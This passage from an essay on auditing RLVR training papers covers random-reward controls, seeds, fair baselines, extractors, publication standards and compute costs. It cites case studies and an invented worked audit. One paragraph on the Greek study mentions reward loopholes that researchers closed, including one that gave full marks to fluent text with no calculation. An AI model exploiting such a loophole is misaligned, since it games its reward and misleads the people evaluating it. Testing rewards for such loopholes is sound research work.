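| Rescore saved responses with a second extractor | Minutes on a laptop | The trained model only writes its answers where the extractor looks | All of it, on every test |
| Rerun the untrained model with other prompts | A few GPU-hours | A bad prompt or a short token limit held the baseline down | Three prompts, one with a worked example |
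| Repeat short tests and compare the models problem by problem | A few GPU-hours | One model was lucky in its sampling | Ten responses per problem |
| Test the saved models on newer problems | A few GPU-hours | The model recalls old test problems | An old and a new edition of one contest |
| Draw many responses per problem | Up to a few GPU-days | Training only made the model more reliable | 64 responses each, if the paper claims new ability |
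| Train once with random rewards | One training run | The gain doesn't need the reward's information | One run as long as the main one |
| Repeat the main run | One run per seed | The training seed was lucky | Two more seeds |
| Train with a simpler reward | One run per seed | The usual reward, or a format reward, works as well | The usual reward, if the paper proposes a new one |
| Repeat the main and random runs on another model family | At least two runs | The gain depends on one family's habits | One run of each on an OLMo model |
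| Train many seeds in both arms | Ten or more runs | The difference between the arms is chance | More random runs than main ones |

The evaluation checks take little compute for small models. Lyu generated all the responses for the main extractor comparison in 29.7 GPU-hours, using 12 models on eight tests with two prompts.

If a group has the compute for only one more training run, it should choose that run based on how much of the gain remains after the evaluation checks. Suppose runs of the recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points. If 15 points remain, chance is unlikely to explain them, because the run would have to score three standard deviations above the recipe's average. Random rewards have produced gains that large, so the group should train with random rewards first. If only 4 points remain, a lucky seed could account for all of them, and repeating the main run makes more sense.

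### A frozen plan and a flat control

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, from August 2026, is a good example of study planning. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach several models to reason in Greek, then applied reinforcement learning to one of them, a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters. It uses only about 4 billion of those parameters for each token, so it is small only in the compute it needs to run.

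One team compared training sets using single runs for weeks before measuring the noise between runs. When they trained one supervised configuration with three seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting, so they dropped five conclusions.

They set the rules for the reinforcement learning before the first update. Their main target was *format fallback*, the share of responses that lack the requested final answer line and so force the scorer to search the rest of the text. They would claim a repair only if fallback dropped below 10 percent. They would withdraw any result that the random-reward arm matched, and they would not count an accuracy change of less than 7.7 points as a gain. They also tested their reward against 28 kinds of bad response and closed three loopholes, including one that gave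 full marks to fluent text with no calculation.

All the arms used the same 2,000 prompts, seed and number of steps, and each took about 78 GPU-hours.

| Measure (%) | Before | Random reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format fallback | 24.1 | 22.1 | 2.5 |
| Answers leaking into the reasoning | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 73.7 | 74.0 | 77.2 |

Because of the frozen rules, the researchers claimed the first two results but not the 3.5-point rise in accuracy. Another arm also rewarded the model for obeying an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question. Compliance rose from 44.8 to 53.9 percent. The researchers had set a threshold of 60 percent for calling the behaviour trainable, so they reported only a partial response to the reward.

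The design gives good evidence that the reward repaired the format. The three arms with informative rewards ended with fallback between 2.5 and 5.6 percent, at least 16.5 points below the random arm. The flat control rules out a gain that needed no information from the reward. The researchers say it also rules out elicitation, but the model already wrote the answer line in three quarters of its responses, so training strengthened an existing behaviour.

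The most important missing control is a second seed. Each arm ran only once, and Mao and colleagues found that random-reward runs from one checkpoint can end far apart. Fallback also varied widely across the three supervised runs, from 3 to 41 percent. The reinforcement learning arms all started from one checkpoint and probably vary less, but the study did not measure by how much. A second seed for the real and random arms would have taken about 156 GPU-hours.

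The design also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the reward. The real reward favoured correct answers, the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit. No arm rewarded correctness alone, so it isn't clear whether the repair needed an explicit format reward.

The accuracy rule was also more lenient than it looks. If runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as the three supervised runs suggest, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by 7.7 points or more about one time in five. The difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant at the usual level. This didn't affect the result here, because the accuracy gain was below 7.7 points.

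### Three seeds but no random arm

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, from September 2026, has the repeated runs that the Greek study lacks, but no random-reward control. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. They tested the model on 51,713 questions from seven question sets. The main score was the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one, averaged over the seven sets.

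The study compared three rewards. The first gave credit only for an exact match. The second gave partial credit for word overlap with the right answer. The third did the same but gave any well-formed response at least 0.1. The table gives each run's best score in the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs covered.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
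| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Word overlap with minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The untrained model scored 0.092. To make this baseline fair, the researchers replaced a long default prompt with a short one before training, which raised the untrained model's score 6.6-fold. Choosing the best of 12 short versions raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. If those factors also applied to the seven-set average, the original prompt would have given a baseline of about 0.008. The best run, which reached 0.352 after more training, would have shown a gain of more than 40-fold instead of 3.8-fold. The researchers also tested published models from an earlier project in their own set-up and got within 2.5 points of the published scores.

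The study shows that this training pipeline greatly improves this model's scores, including on six question sets the model never trained on. Even the worst of the nine runs gained 0.157, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The ranking of the rewards is less certain. Exact match came last with all three seeds. If the rewards were equally good, a reward named in advance would have a (1/3)³ = 1/27 chance of coming last all three times, or about 0.037. The researchers point out that the chance that one of the three rewards would do so is 3/27, or about 0.11. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported results, and they consider only the gap at seed 44 to be clearly larger than the resulting bias. When they used each seed's full training length, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds.

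Much of the difference between the rewards came from how often the models gave an answer. On the four question sets that require several facts, the models trained on exact match ended 22.8 percent of their attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7 and 5.0 percent for the other two rewards. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate. The finished attempts cover different questions for each reward, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it makes format a plausible explanation for the difference.

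All three rewards depended on the right answer, so the study can't show how much of the gain from 0.092 needed that information. An arm with random rewards would test this. An arm that rewarded any finished answer would be even more useful, since it would show how much the model gained from learning to stop searching and answer. A full run of about 312 steps cost $120 to $140, so three control runs of 180 steps would have cost roughly $210 to $240. The researchers also say they had no supervised control, which they would need to support a claim about reinforcement learning in particular.

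### An invented result, audited

Suppose a paper reports that training with correctness rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 50 to 74 percent.

The first checks need no training. With a proper prompt and a second extractor, the untrained model scores 65 percent and the trained one 75. The gain is now 10 points, so 14 points of the original 24-point gain were an artifact of the measurement.

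Next, the researchers train more models and score them all in the same way at a step fixed in advance. Five runs with true rewards average 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Eight runs with random rewards average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 6. The difference between the arms is 5 points, about a fifth of the published gain, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{6^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.8 + 4.5} \approx 2.30$$

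With so few runs, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain. Welch's method allows for this and for the unequal spreads, and gives a multiplier of about 2.25 for a 95 percent interval. The margin is 2.25 × 2.30 ≈ 5.2 points, so the interval runs from about −0.2 to 10.2. Using 1.96, the multiplier for a large number of runs, would have given 0.5 to 9.5, which wrongly excludes zero.

The paper may claim that its whole recipe raised this model's score on this test by about 10 points, with an interval of 7.5 to 12.5 if we treat the untrained model's 65 percent as exact. It may also report that true rewards did 5 points better than random ones on average, as long as it gives the interval for that difference and states that the experiment did not establish an effect of the reward.

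The results don't support a claim of a 24-point improvement in reasoning. They also don't show that correctness information is useless here, because the interval for its effect includes 10 points. Even the benefit of random rewards is uncertain, since their 5-point gain over the untrained model has an interval of about 0 to 10. Claims about mathematics in general or about new ability would need the further checks in the table.

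If the researchers can do eight more runs, they should add them to the random arm, which contributes 4.5 of the 5.3 under the square root. With 16 random runs and the same averages and spreads, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 8.7. Adding eight true-reward runs instead would leave it at roughly −0.1 to 10.1. The researchers should choose the new total number of runs before they start, because adding runs until an interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely.

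### What to publish

Readers can repeat most of this audit themselves if the researchers publish the following:

- The exact prompts and chat templates for both models, with the temperature, the token limit and the number of attempts.
- The extractor's name, version and code, and how often it finds an answer in the untrained model's responses.
- Every response behind the main scores, from the untrained model as well as the trained ones.
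- The score of every training run in every arm, not only the averages.
- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether the researchers set it before or after seeing test scores.
- Failed and abandoned runs, with the reason for stopping each one.

Saved responses also make it much easier for researchers to tell a broken scorer from a changed test. In the Greek study, a new test of the starting model gave a format fallback of 1.1 percent instead of 24. The researchers rescored the old responses and got 24.1 percent again, so the scorer had not changed. They found that a default setting had switched off the model's reasoning in the new test.

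The files can be large, but this is manageable. Lyu published a digital fingerprint for each of 264 response files, included eight of the files with the paper, and offered the rest on request. Anyone who gets a file later can use its fingerprint to check that it hasn't changed.

Reporting failed runs matters because, as Verma complains, published papers mostly describe the runs that worked. Verma's own book includes a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell, which would have looked like a success to a reader who saw only the reward curve.

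### Proposed standards and actual practice

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers on RLVR, which has three parts.

A study should give the untrained and trained models the same sampling budget. The paper should plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both and report the mean and spread over at least three seeds. The study should also measure how willing each model is to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Training can make a model guess where it used to decline, so the paper should report how often each model gives no answer and compare accuracy on the questions both attempted. If a language model grades the answers, the researchers should test how much the scores change with the grading prompt. They should also check for contamination and include at least one test that shows no sign of it.

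To show the need for matched budgets, Tu and colleagues retested seven published models in the same set-up. On AIME 2024, the best-known test, six of the seven scored lower than their makers had reported. The largest gap was 15.8 points, for Open-RS3, and the others were below 8. Across all 14 comparisons, which include other tests, eight published scores were higher than the retest and six were lower, so the published scores were unreliable in both directions.

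The standard has a serious gap for anyone asking what caused a gain. Its requirements all concern evaluation, so a paper could meet every one without a control training run. It is also unclear whether the seed requirement applies to training. In Tu and colleagues' own results, the three seeds repeat only the test.

The little evidence on how often papers meet such standards is discouraging. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of ways to assign credit to individual steps in reinforcement learning, checked the full text of 42 papers and found repeated training runs in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and related systems. The review covers one topic and measures what papers report, not how good their methods are. Still, a reader of a typical reasoning paper in that set can't tell whether a second run would have given the same result.

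### The cost objection

The usual explanation for omitting error bars is a lack of money. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers "No" to the question about error bars in its conference checklist and cites a limited computing and financial budget. It adds that its evaluation resembles that of earlier influential papers, so custom also plays a part.

The strength of the objection depends on the price of a run. The invented audit's 13 training runs would cost about $550 at the $42 that Dang and Ngo paid to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and $1,560 to $1,820 at the search-agent study's price for a full run. Shao and colleagues used eight GPUs for about a day per run. With their set-up, the audit would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, and repeating it on a second model family would double that. Many university groups could afford the least expensive of these options but not the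 most expensive.

Evaluation can also take a lot of compute. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours to test several dozen models, some very large, with 32 responses per problem. They accept the extra compute as a necessary trade-off when people use the results to justify deploying a model. That argument is weaker for a student paper about a 1.5-billion-parameter model that nobody will deploy.

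A fixed number of seeds would be a poor rule because runs vary much more in some studies than in others. Zheng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter programming models with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per arm can reliably detect a difference of 2.3 points. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 10 points. Five runs per method were more than enough in *SD-Search* (2026), which compared two reinforcement learning methods on a 3-billion-parameter search model. The averages were 0.428 and 0.404, each with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the better method led with every seed.

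A small group with the budget for twelve training runs can compare twelve variants of a method once each, or two arms six times each. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, six runs per arm can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, whereas one run per arm needs a difference of about 20. Many papers would be more convincing if they tested fewer variants with more runs of each.

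Some groups cannot afford many-seed controls for expensive models, and a journal that required them from everyone would leave such research to large companies. But every group should still run the checks that need little compute, which have removed much of the apparent gain in some published comparisons. A group that can afford only one training run can rescore the model's responses, test the untrained model fairly and publish everything it saved, so that someone with more GPUs can run the controls. It can report that the recipe produced one model with a higher score. Reviewers should accept that as a result, and ask for more runs only if the group also explains why the score rose.
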